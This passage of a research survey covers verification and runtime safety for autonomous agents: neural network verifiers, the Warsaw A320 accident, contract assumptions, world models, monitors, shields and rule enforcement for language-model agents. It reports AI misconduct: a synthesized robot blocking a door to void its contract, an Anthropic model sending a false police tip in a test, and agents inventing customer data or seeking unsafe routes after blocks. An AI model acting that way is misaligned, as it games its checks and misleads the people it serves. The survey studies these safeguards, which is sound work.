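| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Classifiers for small photographs, 100 classes | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained to be easier to certify | 38 of 60 |

The control systems are the most similar to the inspection robot. Each network includes a model of the system's motion, and one of the properties is that a safe state always leads to another safe state, as in the two-neuron example. The proof has to cover the whole range of states, not just those near a few examples. But these networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and all have far fewer inputs than the thousands a camera provides.

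The image results are worse than they would be on ordinary questions because the organisers of those tests chose hard ones. For the classifiers in the last row, an earlier run on 60,000 unselected questions left only 5% unsettled after 1,000 seconds each. The competition also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which is far smaller than a modern language model.

Proofs about image classifiers usually show that small changes to the pixels of a particular picture cannot change the classifier's answer. One classifier in the competition labelled 83.5% of its test pictures correctly, and its answer was provably both correct and stable for 66.0% of them. The owner can learn little from this about how the classifier will handle a picture outside the test set, such as one of a new type of glass door.

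The verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues found at least one wrong or unsupported answer from 8 of the 13 tools, including the winner. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, had none, although AI wrote much of its code. A verifier can produce a proof for a separate program to check, but *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that such proofs tend to be extremely large, and proposes removing unnecessary steps. Many verifiers also reason about exact numbers, while a real network rounds at every step, so a property that holds by a very small margin in the proof could fail on the robot's own computer.

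### Reusing a proof after retraining

Retraining usually changes many of a network's numbers slightly. One way to keep a proof valid is to make it cover a range of networks from the start. In the two-neuron example, we can replace the first 0.5 in the formula for v with w. The induction works for every w from 0 to 1, so after retraining that changes only w, the robot only has to check that w is in that range. If w rose to 1.2, a robot 3 metres from an obstacle would drive 2.4 metres in the next second and end up 0.6 metres away. In a real network, thousands of numbers change together, and the range over which a verifier can complete the proof may be too narrow to be useful.

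Another approach is to reuse parts of the old calculation. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes several earlier tools of this kind. IVAN records which case splits worked on the old network and tries them first on the new one. For the two-neuron network, it would start with the split at x = 3. A poor choice of split only wastes time, because the verifier still has to prove each case for the new network. FANC transfers bounds between approximate versions of a network. The paper's own method keeps the network fixed and reuses results when the verification question changes, so it doesn't solve the retraining problem.

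Das and colleagues studied a method based on templates, which are ranges of values partway through the network for which the verifier has already proved the property. In the example, if h₁ is between 0 and 2 and h₂ is 0, then v is at most 1. The verifier needs no further calculation for any later question whose values fall inside these ranges. A template depends only on the layers after it, so in principle it survives retraining that changes only earlier layers, but it is no longer valid once a later layer changes. Earlier researchers used templates on a single network or on copies with rounded numbers, which is easier than using them after retraining.

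The time that templates can save is also limited. In a network with seven layers that each take equally long to verify, a template after the second layer lets the verifier skip the last five when a question matches. If 60% of questions match, total verification time falls by about 43%. If only 10% match, it falls by 7%, and building and searching the templates may take longer than the time saved. Das and colleagues found that templates sometimes made verification slower. A template has to be broad enough to match many questions, but a broad one often includes so many unstable neurons that the verifier can't prove it. Their tool determines where to use templates and whether to use them at all. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method.

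For now, an engineer who retrains a network should usually expect to repeat most of the verification. That may be acceptable for a robot that retrains a small network overnight at its dock. It is much harder for a robot that continually adjusts its network while it drives, unless it keeps using the old network until the new one has passed verification.

The rest of the robot's proofs may not need repeating. *Learning to Formulate* (2026), which concerns the design of computer hardware and software, describes a system that records which proofs depend on which definitions and assumptions. After a change, the system rechecks everything that depends on the changed part and keeps the rest. For the inspection robot, a new speed network would require a new proof about the distance to obstacles, but not a new proof that the emergency brake responds to its button.

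This works only if the record of dependencies is complete. Suppose the proof of the robot's stopping distance assumes a top speed of 1 metre per second, and nobody recorded that this limit came from the old network. If the new network drives the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the system will keep the old proof even though the robot may need more than twice the distance to stop.

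## What is a guarantee worth when the world breaks its assumptions?

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died, a pilot and a passenger. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the aircraft's software kept the spoilers and thrust reversers locked for about nine seconds after the first wheels touched down.

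Spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift and so press the aircraft's weight onto its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Either could cause a crash if it came on in flight, so the software released them only when sensors indicated a landing:

- The spoilers needed a load of at least 6.3 tonnes on each of the two main landing gear legs, or wheels on both legs turning faster than 72 knots.
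- The thrust reversers needed the load on both legs.

The wheel brakes also depended on how fast the wheels were turning, although the report gives two different accounts of the threshold.

The landing did not meet these conditions at first. The tower had warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and the crew had added about 20 knots to their approach speed. The safety researcher Peter Ladkin explains in his notes to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* that extra speed protects against a sudden loss of lift, but if the loss never comes, the aircraft arrives fast, with its wings still holding it up. A weather front had also turned the wind into a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The crew banked right to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first, 770 metres down the runway. The left landing gear did not register a landing until the 1,525-metre mark.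 The tyres were probably also sliding on a film of water, and the crew could not override the locks.

The aircraft left the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots (133 kilometres per hour). At its average rate of braking, it would have needed about another 310 metres to stop. It had covered 755 metres between the two touchdowns, so releasing the spoilers and reversers at the first might well have prevented the crash.

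### Assumptions and guarantees

The software did what its designers had specified. In effect, they had given it a contract, which has the form "if the environment behaves like this, the system guarantees that". For the spoilers, the contract was roughly

□ (onRunway → signal) → □ ((onRunway ∧ selected) → spoilersOut)

where "signal" means that the sensors indicate a landing and "selected" means that the crew has switched the spoilers on. Everything before the middle arrow is the environment assumption, and everything after it is the guarantee. At Warsaw the assumption was false for nine seconds. The software therefore kept its contract, but only vacuously, while the aircraft used up the runway.

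A second contract guaranteed that the spoilers never come out in the air if the sensors never give the signal in the air. Loosening the landing conditions would make the first contract more useful and the second less so. If a load on one leg had been enough, the spoilers would have come out at the first touch at Warsaw, but they could also come out when an aircraft brushes the runway with one wheel and the pilot decides to climb away.

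Harper argues that the braking logic had no design flaw, because braking with the weight on one side could have made the aircraft veer off the runway. He mainly blames air traffic control for giving the crew the wrong wind. The Main Commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes, because their instruments showed the tailwind and they could still have climbed away and tried again. It added that the design of the braking systems had limited what the crew could do, and recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency override. Harper is right that the software followed its rules correctly, but the choice to infer a landing from leg loads and wheel speeds was as much a part of the design as the software.

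### How the assumption limits the guarantee

Suppose a proof leaves a failure chance of one in a billion per hour as long as its assumption holds, and the assumption fails once in 10,000 hours. The proof guarantees nothing when the assumption fails, so the most an engineer can promise is a failure rate of

0.0001 + 0.000000001 = 0.000100001 per hour

A perfect proof would remove only the final 1. Halving the number of broken assumptions would halve the total.

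Most broken assumptions do no harm. If one in a hundred leads to an accident, the accident rate is about one in a million hours, which is still a thousand times the figure in the proof. The "one in a hundred" also has to come from tests or accident records, because the proof doesn't cover cases where its assumptions fail. And a break once in 10,000 hours becomes frequent when a product sells well. A single robot running day and night would take about 14 months to reach 10,000 hours, but a fleet of 1,000 robots working ten hours a day would average one broken assumption every day.

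The one-in-a-billion target itself rests on an assumption about the environment. Harper traces it to advice on certifying large aircraft. These had about one fatal accident per million flying hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. If an aircraft has 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, each one may occur at a rate of

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

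This calculation puts weather and human error in the other nine-tenths of accidents, assuming that a pilot deals with the surroundings. An agent that replaces the pilot also becomes responsible for much of that share, so meeting the old target for internal failures would be little evidence of its overall safety.

Harper suggests that it may not be worth reducing internal failures below about a tenth of the risk from the environment. In the example, that would be one failure in 100,000 hours if every broken assumption caused an accident. This is sensible advice about where to put effort, but it treats the environmental risk as fixed. Engineers can often reduce that risk by designing for a weaker assumption.

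### Controllers that make the assumption false

In synthesis, a program constructs the controller from the contract, instead of an engineer writing it and then verifying it. The program treats the task as a game between the robot and its environment, and searches for a strategy that makes the contract true whatever the environment does. The contract is true whenever its assumption is false, so a strategy that makes the assumption false also wins the game.

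Take the inspection robot's alarm rule, which depends on locked doors eventually opening:

□ (locked → ◇ open) → □ (alarm → ◇ inspected)

Suppose the door of room 4 opens outwards into the corridor. A robot that parks against the door keeps it shut for ever. This makes the assumption false, so the robot satisfies the contract without inspecting anything. The formula allows this strategy. A synthesis program has no particular reason to choose it, but its search may find it first.

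The engineer can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing an assumption that the robot can't influence. "The caretaker unlocks every door within a day" is safer than "every locked door eventually opens", because a parked robot can block a door from opening but doesn't stop anyone from unlocking it. But many useful assumptions are about how people move around the robot, and people react to what it does, so the robot can influence whether those assumptions hold.

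A more general remedy is to add a condition to the search for a controller: whatever has happened so far, the environment must still be able to satisfy the assumption while the controller follows its strategy. The parked robot fails this test because the door cannot open while the robot stays there. It would pass a weaker test of whether the door could open if the robot behaved differently, since the robot can move away, though it never does. An engineer can also apply the stronger test to a finished controller, using a model checker to verify that every reachable state has a continuation in which the assumption holds.

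The order of events can create another loophole. Suppose the contract assumes that nobody ever pushes the robot, and guarantees that it never enters a private office:

□ ¬pushed → □ ¬inOffice

A robot that drives into an office at 10:00 has satisfied this contract if somebody pushes it out at 10:05. The weaker "until" closes the gap:

¬inOffice W pushed

The robot now has to stay out of offices at least until the first push, so a push at 10:05 doesn't excuse an earlier entry. But after one push, it may enter any office for the rest of its working life, so the formula doesn't help an owner who wants the robot to recover from a brief disturbance.

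### Measuring how much a design tolerates

An engineer can ask how far an assumption can fail before the guarantee no longer holds. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2016) describes a method by Ehlers and Topcu that answers this for "glitches", or temporary violations of an assumption. The method searches for controllers that withstand glitches, and compares how many each can withstand with how long it takes to recover. For the inspection robot, one controller might withstand three bad sensor readings in a row if ten good ones follow, while another withstands only one but recovers after two good readings. The better choice depends on whether the sensor tends to fail in long bursts or in frequent short ones.

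For a physical quantity, the tolerance is often a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the robot drives at 1 metre per second and starts braking 0.8 metres from an obstacle. On dry carpet it brakes at 1 metre per second squared and stops within 0.5 metres. To stop within 0.8 metres, it needs only

1² ÷ (2 × 0.8) = 0.625 metres per second squared

The guarantee therefore still holds if the robot loses up to 37.5% of its braking. The engineer can replace the assumption "the carpet is dry" with the weaker assumption "the robot can brake at 0.625 or more", which the robot can check by measurement.

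The A320's crew had a limit but no such figure for the effect of exceeding it. Their manual put the landing distance on a runway under 6 millimetres of water at 1,637 metres in still air and 1,964 metres with a 10-knot tailwind, both well within the 2,800 metres available. It had no figures for stronger tailwinds. It allowed up to 20 knots of extra speed in case of windshear, but didn't explain how to work out the landing distance with that extra speed.

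### Weakening a requirement and restoring it

When conditions exceed what a design tolerates, the robot can sometimes fall back on a weaker requirement. A requirement is weaker than the original if every trace that satisfies the original also satisfies it. For example, "reach the alarm within 15 minutes" is weaker than "reach the alarm within five minutes".

Chu and Garlan (2024), in *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation*, built software that weakens requirements in this way during a mission and restores them afterwards. They tested it on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. Each requirement has an ideal form and a minimum form, and the software may choose anything in between:

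| Requirement | Ideal | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| When visibility drops below 20 metres, get within 10 metres of the pipeline | Within 5 seconds | Within 15 seconds |
| Keep up enough thrust to finish on time | More than 100 newtons | More than 50 newtons |

The software uses signal temporal logic to measure how nearly the vehicle meets a requirement, because this logic gives each formula a margin as well as a verdict. If the thrust must stay above 100 newtons and the readings are 110 and 80, the margin is −20. With a limit of 70, the same readings give a margin of 10. When a thruster fails or the water turns murky, a solver searches for the least weakened requirement that the vehicle can still meet, and for the actions that meet it. When conditions improve, it searches for the strongest requirement that the vehicle can now meet.

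Chu and Garlan compared this with TOMASys, an earlier system whose responses are fixed at design time, in 100 randomly generated scenarios. With the new software, the vehicle inspected 86.10 metres of pipeline on average, against 49.63 metres with TOMASys, but its results varied more, with a standard deviation of 36.68 metres against 23.30. The gain may not come mainly from changing the requirements, because the new software also plans its actions afresh each time, while TOMASys dives by a preset amount when it loses sight of the pipeline. The experiment didn't test how much of the improvement fresh planning would produce with fixed requirements.

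The extra computing took 0.35 of the 0.5 seconds available in each control cycle. That caused no noticeable delays on a desktop computer, but it leaves little margin for a slower computer on board a real vehicle. In fewer than 2% of adaptations, the solver found no achievable requirement within the permitted range.

The method also makes assumptions. The solver predicts the vehicle's motion with a model that leaves out water currents. Ideally, the software would weaken a requirement whenever no possible response could guarantee meeting it. Checking this continually would take too long, so the software watches for listed events, such as a thruster failure. In an open environment, an event that nobody listed would not trigger any weakening. Chu and Garlan add that the method doesn't suit hard safety requirements such as collision avoidance. An owner may accept a late inspection, but weakening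 the requirement to avoid hitting someone would be unacceptable.

### Choosing the compromise in advance

An engineer can also study the possible compromises before building the robot. Morse and colleagues did this for a home robot that serves a person with memory loss, who wanders unpredictably around a grid of 49 squares. They wanted the robot to move slowly for safety but still be prompt. Six speed limits and ten time limits give 60 specifications, from "speed 1, within one cycle" to "speed 6, within ten cycles".

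For each specification, the probabilistic model checker PRISM calculated the robot's chance of serving the person in time. The robot could not meet the strictest specification. With more than 5 units of battery charge at the start, three compromises gave an acceptable chance of success: speed 4 within four cycles, speed 3 within five, and speed 2 within six. None of the three is weaker than another, because a stricter speed limit comes with a looser time limit, so a person has to choose. Morse and colleagues preferred the slowest for safety. The same calculation can reveal a "cliff edge", a speed limit above which success is almost certain and going faster gains little.

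The probabilities are for the worst starting position, which makes them cautious. But they assume that the robot always picks the best available action, so they describe what some controller could achieve, not what the finished robot will do. They also depend on the model of the person, which assumes that the person wanders at random. Someone who follows the robot or avoids it might be much easier or harder to serve.

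### Assumptions about other programs

Software has an environment too, which includes the other programs that call it. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published OSS-Verify, in which an AI agent proves that widely used open-source libraries never crash. To avoid writing specifications, they reused each library's fuzz harness, a short test program that feeds the library random data. They applied the method to 239 entry points in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pre-QED* that these proofs cover much less than they seem to, because a fuzz harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls.

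Their example is a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The harness reads only once, and one can prove that it never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes. But if a program opens a 64-byte stream and requests 40 bytes twice, only 24 bytes remain after the first read. The library limits the second request to the length of the whole stream instead of to those 24 bytes, so it reads 16 bytes past the end. The proof is correct, but only under the environment assumption that a program never reads twice.

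Lim and colleagues propose replacing these tests with "verification harnesses", which turn their input into any sequence of legal calls. AI agents read a library's code and documentation, extract the rules for using it, and write those about the order of calls in temporal logic. For the example, one rule is

(¬read W open) ∧ □ (close → X (¬read W open))

This means that a program may read only while the stream is open. The harness skips any call that would break a rule. A proof about the harness would then hold for every program that obeys the rules, and trying to verify the example library would expose the second read.

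Lim and colleagues built harnesses for 29 libraries, with 234 temporal rules in total. The new harnesses call 89.3% of a library's functions on average, compared with 22.1% for the old ones. These figures understate the difference in one respect, because a fuzz harness can call every function and still use only one order. Testing with the new harnesses also found new bugs. Lim and colleagues released the 29 as verification challenges, and nobody has yet completed a proof for any of them. The proofs will be harder because the prover has to find a fact that stays true through any number of calls, such as "the reading position never passes the end of the stream".

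The example also shows how easily a narrow assumption gets into a harness meant to be general. The harness keeps only one stream open at a time, although Lim and colleagues elsewhere count several open streams as legal. Its read requests stop at 63 bytes, although its own rules allow 64. A proof that uses this harness would miss a bug that needs two open streams or a 64-byte request. Lim and colleagues reviewed all their harnesses by hand, and left out two libraries with more than 2,000 functions each because nobody could properly review harnesses that large.

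### Verifying against a model of the world

Office buildings don't come with the kind of documentation that explains how to call a software library. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes writing an equivalent. Its approach has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

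The world model lets the verifier reason about outcomes as well as outputs. Without one, an engineer can prove that a robot sends a stop command, but not that anybody is safer as a result. This is the opposite choice from verifying only what an agent believes. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The examples for the inspection robot are illustrations:

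| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | A robot trained in three offices |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can interpret | A network that predicts the next camera image |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, tested against models that people wrote | Learned rules about doors, compared with known ones |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have checked in full | The same rules after building staff have checked each one |
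| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | A braking model derived from the laws of motion |
| 5 | None; the requirement holds in every possible world | "Never send the commands to stop and to drive together" |

A system can mix levels, for example by using level 4 for its brakes and level 2 for the people around it. The model can also allow a person to take any action in a given set, without assigning probabilities. This avoids having to predict which action the person will take, but a larger set makes a guarantee harder to obtain. If the set includes sprinting into the robot from behind a corner, no controller can guarantee that the person and the robot never touch.

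The obvious objection is that no model of an open world is complete, and Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies. One is that the guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This guarantee allows for errors in the model, but it weakens quickly over time. With one step per second and an error chance ε of one in a million per step, it falls to about 92% for one day and 7% for 30 days. The real robot may do much better, since most model errors are harmless, but the proof doesn't show that. Past data can provide an estimate of ε for familiar situations, but not for a type of event that has never happened.

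They also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That may be true of the most extreme dangers. But a system can be good at reaching its own goal without predicting its side effects, and a model inside a neural network may be accurate but unusable by a verifier. Ordinary accidents, like the one at Warsaw, don't require a reliable plan.

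The most convincing reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that people can inspect and monitor them. Anyone who relies on a million-mile test drive, for instance, assumes that other drivers will keep behaving as they did during the test, but those drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, although it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee will be strong enough to be useful.

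### Learning the model and its errors

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that an agent should learn its world model from experience, along with a bound on the model's error. A verifier checks the agent's behaviour on the model, and the error bound carries the result over to the real environment. Suppose the model gives a 0.1% chance of a collision in 200 steps, and its predicted probabilities are wrong by at most 0.01 percentage points per step. The real chance is then at most 0.1% + 200 × 0.01% = 2.1%. Almost all of that comes from the error bound, so a more accurate model could lower the total far more than a better controller could.

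The agent would keep comparing its predictions with what happens and update the bound as it learns. If the safety margin became too small, the verifier could reject a change in behaviour or have the agent collect more data. One existing method, safe policy improvement, keeps every world model consistent with the data and accepts a change only if it is an improvement under all of them.

Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never been there when forklifts were using it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified, however high the model's confidence. Current estimates of model error are often unreliable for this purpose because they assume that the robot has explored everywhere or that its data will keep coming from the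 same places.

Parts of the proposal already work. Engineers have verified controllers for aircraft and cars against hand-written models, in settings that were known or controllable. Since 2022, Delgrange and co-authors have learned world models with a measurable error and used them to verify a neural network's learned behaviour. In 2026 they extended the theory of safe policy improvement to deep neural networks, but without a practical algorithm that uses the model to choose actions. The full system, which would keep its guarantees while exploring an open environment, is still a plan, and Delgrange's paper reports no new experiments.

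For places the agent has never seen, Delgrange suggests that a language model could write a small program describing how the new area works. A verifier would check the program, and the agent would explore, compare the program with what it finds, and revise it. This could produce a usable model much faster than learning from nothing, but the program may still leave out the forklifts. If the robot has used the shortcut 30 times without meeting a forklift, and the chance of meeting one is the same on every trip, that chance could still be almost 10% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Getting this upper limit below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clear trips, and a new delivery schedule could change the chance and make those trips irrelevant.

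## Can checks during operation make up for missing proofs?

Engineers often can't give a complete proof of how an agent will behave if it is a robot that retrains its network every night or a language model that writes its plan as it goes. But a small program can check the agent's actions while it runs, and engineers can often verify that program.

### From a formula to a monitor

The bumper rule requires the robot to be stationary one step after any contact with its bumper:

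□ (bumperPressed → X stopped)

To turn this into a monitor, an engineer works out what the rest of the run must satisfy after each possible step. At the start, it must satisfy the whole rule. A step without contact changes nothing. After a contact, the robot must also be stationary in the next state. Apart from a violation, these are the only two situations that can arise, so the monitor needs three states:

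| Monitor's state | What happens in this step | Monitor's next state |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | No contact | Clear |
| Clear | Contact | Stop due |
| Stop due | Robot stationary, no contact | Clear |
| Stop due | Robot stationary, contact | Stop due |
| Stop due | Robot still moving | Violated |

Once the monitor reaches "violated", it stays there. It looks up one row per step, so it doesn't have to store the trace, and the time per step doesn't grow. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, note that known methods can produce such a table for any safety property in linear temporal logic, although a long formula can need a very large one. Liveness rules such as the alarm rule don't have a table of this kind, because no finite trace can show that they have been violated.

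The monitor also needs code that decides whether "contact" is true. If that code reads the bumper switch only twice a second, it may miss a brief touch, and the monitor will stay in "Clear".

A monitor like this one reports a violation after it has happened, which is too late for the collision rule. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge, while everything still looks normal. To prevent a violation, the checking program has to identify the states from which it can still be avoided.

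### Handing over to a simpler controller

The simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, uses two controllers. The main controller does the robot's work and can be of any kind, including a network that keeps learning. The fallback controller does much less, but engineers have proved that it keeps the robot safe if it takes over in any of a certain set of states. A monitor lets the main controller run only while the robot is guaranteed to be in one of those states at the next check.

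Suppose the inspection robot has a top speed of 1 metre per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, the fallback controller only brakes, and the monitor checks the distance to the nearest stationary obstacle ten times a second. From top speed, the robot needs 0.5 metres to stop. It can travel another 0.1 metres between checks, so the fallback controller must take over if a check finds an obstacle within 0.6 metres. If the threshold were 0.55 metres, a robot just over 0.55 metres away at one check could be just over 0.45 metres away at the next, which is too close to stop.

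The proof covers the fallback controller and the monitor but not the main controller, so it still holds after the main controller is retrained, which is a large advantage for an adaptive agent. Something other than the network, such as a limit in the motors, has to cap the robot's speed, because the 0.6-metre limit would be too short if the network could make the robot go faster.

The design still relies on the robot's sensors and on assumptions about the environment, such as how well the robot brakes on a wet floor. It also doesn't guarantee progress. If the main controller keeps steering the robot toward the same obstacle, the fallback controller will keep stopping the robot, and it will never reach the alarm.

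### Removing unsafe actions

A shield intervenes in single decisions instead of taking over control. Alshiekh and colleagues describe placing it either before the agent, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one. In both cases, the shield should forbid only actions that could lead to a violation.

If chance plays no part, a program can compute the shield by working backwards from the unsafe states, much as in the search for dead ends. It marks these and every state from which the environment can force the robot into one. The shield permits any action that is certain to keep the robot out of marked states.

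Where outcomes are uncertain, the program calculates probabilities instead. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of ending up in s′, and m(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s′. The shield permits an action if its risk is no higher than a chosen threshold.

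For example, a robot might have to drive along a wet corridor, three tiles wide, beside an open stairwell. Lane A runs along the stairwell, lane B is in the middle, and lane C runs along the wall. The robot can wait, drive forward, or move one lane away from the stairwell. It can't wait in lane A, where the floor slopes. Every move has a 10% chance of failing, in which case the robot slides one lane towards the stairwell, or falls in if it was already in lane A.

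In lanes B and C the robot can wait for ever, so m is 0. In lane A its best choice is to move away, which fails 10% of the time, so m is 0.1. A forward move in lane B therefore has a risk of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The full table is:

| Lane | Wait | Drive forward | Move away from the stairwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not possible | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| C | 0 | 0 | Not possible |

With a threshold of 0.01, the robot may drive in lanes B and C. If it slides into lane A, no action meets the threshold, so Pranger and Könighofer's shield permits only the least risky one, which is to move away.

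With a threshold of 0.001, the robot may drive only in lane C. On average, it slides into lane B after ten moves, where the shield permits it only to wait. It never falls into the stairwell, but it gets stuck in the middle of the corridor.

Under the looser shield, the total risk of a run can exceed the shield's threshold. The shield limits the risk of each decision, assuming the robot takes no further risks afterwards. A robot that drives forward from lane B 100 times takes a 1% risk each time, so its chance of falling is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To limit the risk of the whole run, the shield would have to track the risk the robot has already taken.

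### When the model is wrong

The risks in the table are correct only for the model used to calculate them. Suppose a cleaner polishes the floor and 30% of moves now fail. A forward move in lane B then has a risk of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, nine times the figure in the table, but the shield still permits it. If the robot can slide two lanes at once, lane C is also dangerous, although its risk in the table is zero.

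Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require a conservative model, which allows for everything the real environment can do. Pranger and Könighofer's software can replace chance with an opponent that always picks the worst outcome. In the corridor, the opponent would make every move fail. The robot could then drive in lane C, since a slide would only take it to lane B, where it would have to wait. This guarantee holds however often the robot slips, but it assumes that the robot slides only one lane at a time and knows which lane it is in.

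### Shields for agents that learn

Pranger and Könighofer tested shields on agents that learn by trial and error in simulated grid worlds. In one, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for touching the lava. They trained some agents with a shield, using a threshold of either 0.01 or 0.001, and others without one, and averaged five runs of each setup. Agents with either shield earned high rewards early in training and rarely touched the lava. The agents without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but they fell into the lava throughout training.

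In the other world, an opponent patrolled the grid. The agent lost 1 point if the opponent caught it and 0.01 for every step. The shield's threshold was zero. Agents with the shield quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the opponent, while agents without it never learned to avoid the opponent effectively. The shield therefore helped with the task as well as with safety, probably because the agent didn't have to learn by being caught.

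The results are encouraging, but each shield had a perfect model because the software generated it from the same description that defined the simulated world. The experiment didn't test how the shields perform when the environment differs from their model.

Shields also take a lot of computation. Pranger and Könighofer's software processes every state individually, which limits it to small worlds. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) proposes computing the shield during operation, and only for states that the agent could reach soon. For example, a robot driving down a long corridor could calculate the risks at the next junction on the way, as long as it finished before arriving.

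The shield's position also affects learning. A shield placed before the agent needs a learning algorithm that can accept a list of permitted actions. A shield placed after the agent works with any algorithm, but it can distort what the agent learns, because when the shield replaces an action, the agent sees the result of an action it didn't choose.

### Rules for agents built on language models

Nobody can list all the states of an agent that answers emails or books travel, so engineers mostly write rules about its actions instead. Dantas and colleagues consider monitoring actions against such rules the most mature way to enforce safety on language-model agents. These agents usually choose each action based on what they have just seen, so there is often no complete plan to verify beforehand.

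AgentSpec is a language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. A rule in this style might have stopped the false police tip that one of Anthropic's models sent during a test:

- **Trigger:** the agent is about to submit a form on an outside website.
- **Check:** nobody has approved this submission.
- **Response:** hold the form and ask a person.

Other responses include blocking the action, logging it, and redirecting the agent. Evaluating a rule takes milliseconds. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and every hazardous action by simulated physical agents in its tests.

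Agent-C enforces rules about the order of actions, such as "authenticate the customer before retrieving an order". While the model is writing an action, a solver rules out any continuation that would break a rule, so the model writes a permitted action instead. This resembles a shield placed before the agent. With Agent-C, OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the rules 100% of the time, up from 83.7%, and its score for useful work rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

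ProbGuard is designed to intervene before a violation is imminent. It uses records of earlier runs to estimate how likely each situation is to lead to a violation, and intervenes when the estimate is too high. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. In simulated driving, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. The estimates depend on new runs resembling the recorded ones, so an agent that has learned new behaviour may need new records.

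All these figures could change a good deal. Dantas and colleagues graded the field's nine main claims with a system from medicine and gave seven of them, including those about full compliance and early warnings, the lowest rating. This rating, "very low", means that further studies would probably produce substantially different numbers. Most of these seven claims rest on one or two studies in narrow settings. One person selected the survey's 38 studies, and a later check found 11 others that met its criteria.

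### Does blocking unsafe actions make tasks safe?

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) describe a system that blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings its agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They tested two small models with public weights, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail customer-service tasks. Another language model played the customer.

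Each model worked in three set-ups. In the first, it acted directly. In the second, it played three roles, writing a plan, proposing an action and then checking the proposal. The third kept these roles but added explicit safety rules to the checker's instructions. After a rejection, the model could revise its action, but the system accepted the third attempt even if the checker rejected it. With three runs of every task, this came to 2,970 conversations. A separate program looked for violations, such as changing an order without verifying the customer's identity, skipping a required confirmation, or using invented data.

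The table compares the first set-up with the third:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed safely, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

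Dantas and colleagues summarise the study as showing that enforcement reduces the share of tasks completed safely. The table doesn't support that, because the share was close to zero without a checker and stayed the same or rose slightly with one.

They also attribute the low figures to agents that look for another unsafe route after a block, but the agents broke the rules even when nothing had blocked them. In one conversation without a checker, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test system accepted this and opened an account. GPT-OSS-20B used invented data in 93.7% of its retail conversations.

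A checker might not have helped with John Doe, because it was instructed to approve every search for a customer. The 94% figure for GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks therefore probably leaves out many of the most common violations, and a checker that blocks nearly all the violations it looks for can still miss most of those that occur.

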